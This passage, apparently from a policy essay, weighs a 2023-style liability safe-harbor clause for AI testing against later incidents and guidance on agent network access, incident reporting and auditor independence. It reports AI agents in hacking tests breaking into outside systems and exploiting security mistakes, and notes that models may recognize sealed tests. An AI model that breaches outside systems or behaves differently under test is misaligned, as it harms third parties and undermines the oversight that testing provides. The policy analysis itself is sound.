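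The financial incentives would have the same effect. Say a test run costs a company 100 units in computing and 50 in expected liability to outsiders. Monitoring raises the computing cost to 120 and cuts the expected liability to 10. Under ordinary negligence, monitoring lowers the total from 150 to 130, so the company buys it. Under full protection from liability, monitoring raises the company's total from 100 to 120, so it doesn't.

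Under the narrowest wording, the clause would have done no harm here, because the business could still sue and the company would still have its normal reason to disconnect its tests. But the clause would have shielded the company after release, when its customers' agents went online with flaws that question sets could not reveal.

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their practices within weeks, before any court had ruled on the incidents, so publicity and regulators' questions probably influenced them more than the prospect of damages. A liability shield would not have removed those pressures, so it would have mattered most to a developer that attracted less attention.

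### Risk inside the company

The incidents happened before release, the point by which the clause's tests are supposed to be complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* had warned in January 2026 that harm can arise even if a company never offers a model to outsiders, and recommended that auditors examine internal use, security and decision-making as well as products.

Some company policies had already begun to require safeguards before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires them during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. The 2023 clause would have applied only from release, leaving everything earlier to the company's judgment.

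Federal guidance followed in October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends limiting an agent's network access, where possible to a short list of approved addresses, and sending the necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. It also recommends designing security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in it.

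Anthropic and OpenAI both cut live access entirely for the work in question, while the agencies would permit limited, monitored access. A test on the open internet shows how a model behaves in conditions close to real use, and a model may more easily recognize a sealed test. Nobody yet knows the best compromise, and the agencies wrote that they expect "new technical solutions will continue to reshape the details". A law that fixed either arrangement now would repeat the mistake of the 2023 clause.

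### The case for the old clause

A company that had only followed the 2023 clause would not have attacked anybody's website during a test, because a model answering exam questions has no tools to do so. The newer practice of giving agents realistic hacking tasks caused the accidents, much as electronic displays in light aircraft may have tempted pilots into harder trips.

That weakens the assumption that freezing a practice always reduces safety, but it does not make the old tests safer overall. With those tests, the companies would not have known what their models could do, and the first sign of trouble would have come after release, when far more copies were running.

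Question sets also remain useful for ruling out danger. A model that fails an easy biology exam is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, so a cheap exam may be the only test that makes sense for a small developer with a modest model. The problem is a law that treats the same exam as sufficient for a model that answers nearly every question correctly.

A safe harbor might also have reached developers who were doing no testing. If lawsuits over AI rarely succeed, as van der Merwe and colleagues fear, legal protection would have given those developers a reason to test. The 2023 tests could have prevented some harm in 2024, when they still revealed a good deal. By 2026 they would have been much less useful, but developers who ran them would have had the same legal protection.

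The executive order's definition of red-teaming remains useful because it describes a purpose and names no method. A developer that tested an agent only with exam questions in 2026 would have trouble arguing that this was a serious effort to find the agent's flaws. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to update its computing thresholds regularly. A safe harbor clause that borrowed the definition and the duty to update, and left out the question sets, would have frozen much less, but it would also have given developers less certainty.

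### What lasted

Some ideas from 2023 were just as useful three years later. The executive order required companies to give the government their red-team results and a description of the measures they had taken. That duty did not depend on the type of test, so it would have covered sabotage assessments as well as biology exams.

Incident reporting became more important. Three of the ten federal practices from October 2026 concern it: coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and informing the public. These practices also cover near misses. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 people that examined gaps in preparedness, and lists information sharing among the subjects for future work. If a 2023 safe harbor had required companies to report such incidents in return for protection, the reports would have shown that the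 safe harbor's tests were weak.

Unseen tests also stay useful, because developers cannot train a model to pass questions they have never seen. They address the problem of the carmakers who strengthened only the side of the car that the test would hit. In July 2026, NIST introduced a platform that grades models on data nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends that auditors choose their own measures and protect them from gaming. The questions still go out of date, so someone has to keep writing new ones, but a law can require unseen tests without naming specific ones.

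Independence is hard to secure. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits don't show that METR's findings were wrong, but an investigator who depends on the company for tools is in an awkward position. Outside partners also make mistakes, as the misconfigured tests at Anthropic showed.

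Governments could supply some of that independence. President Trump's June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary government testing of new models, but the review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. AI companies had reportedly pressed for 14.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding from an independent audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. It proposes that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Under the 2023 clause, by contrast, a test passed before release would protect the developer for as long as the model stayed in use.

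### Promises that companies can withdraw

So far the comparison favors flexible practice over fixed law, but flexibility also lets companies promise less. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, says it drew more than 1,000 signatures.

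A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, the least careful company may end up with the most capable models, and the pause will have achieved little. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says that its commitment to scaling safely has not changed and that its guardrails prevent the sort of misbehavior that might call for a pause. But its models had broken into outside systems that summer, and OpenAI, which had also had a breach, did pause.

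If the 2023 clause had protected a developer only while it kept the safety promises it published that year, Anthropic would have lost its legal protection by dropping its pause commitment. The law would have frozen a commitment worth keeping, and critics would have welcomed the lock-in. Under Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, a company could have weakened its promises and stayed protected.

OpenAI's case shows the opposite danger. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it addressed were still theoretical. If the clause had bound OpenAI to that framework, the company could have lost its protection for rewriting it. To separate the two cases, a legislature could hold companies to their promises about when they will stop but let them change their tests. Companies would then have good reason to promise very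 little at the start.

### The age of the NIST framework

The clause's last condition refers to version 1.0 of the NIST framework, from January 2023. NIST called it a living document and promised to review it regularly. As of August 2026 the agency had not replaced it, though it had posted a notice on its website that a revised version was in progress.

The framework has lasted partly because it is so general. A company can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of an agent in 2026 under the same headings it used for a chatbot in 2023. That generality also means a company could follow every heading and still measure the wrong things. For example, a developer could have followed the "measure" function without checking whether a hacking test was online.

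The pending revision also has little to do with testing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A state law that refers to the latest version would adopt those deletions automatically, even if its legislators wanted companies to consider some of those risks. Such a law adopts all of the publisher's revisions, including any made for political reasons.

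NIST has meanwhile put its newer guidance in separate documents, such as a 2024 supplement on generative AI, the October practices on incidents and the November draft on uplift. A safe harbor that named only the framework would have left out all of them. Even one that referred to the "current version" of the framework would have directed a developer in August 2026 to the January 2023 text.
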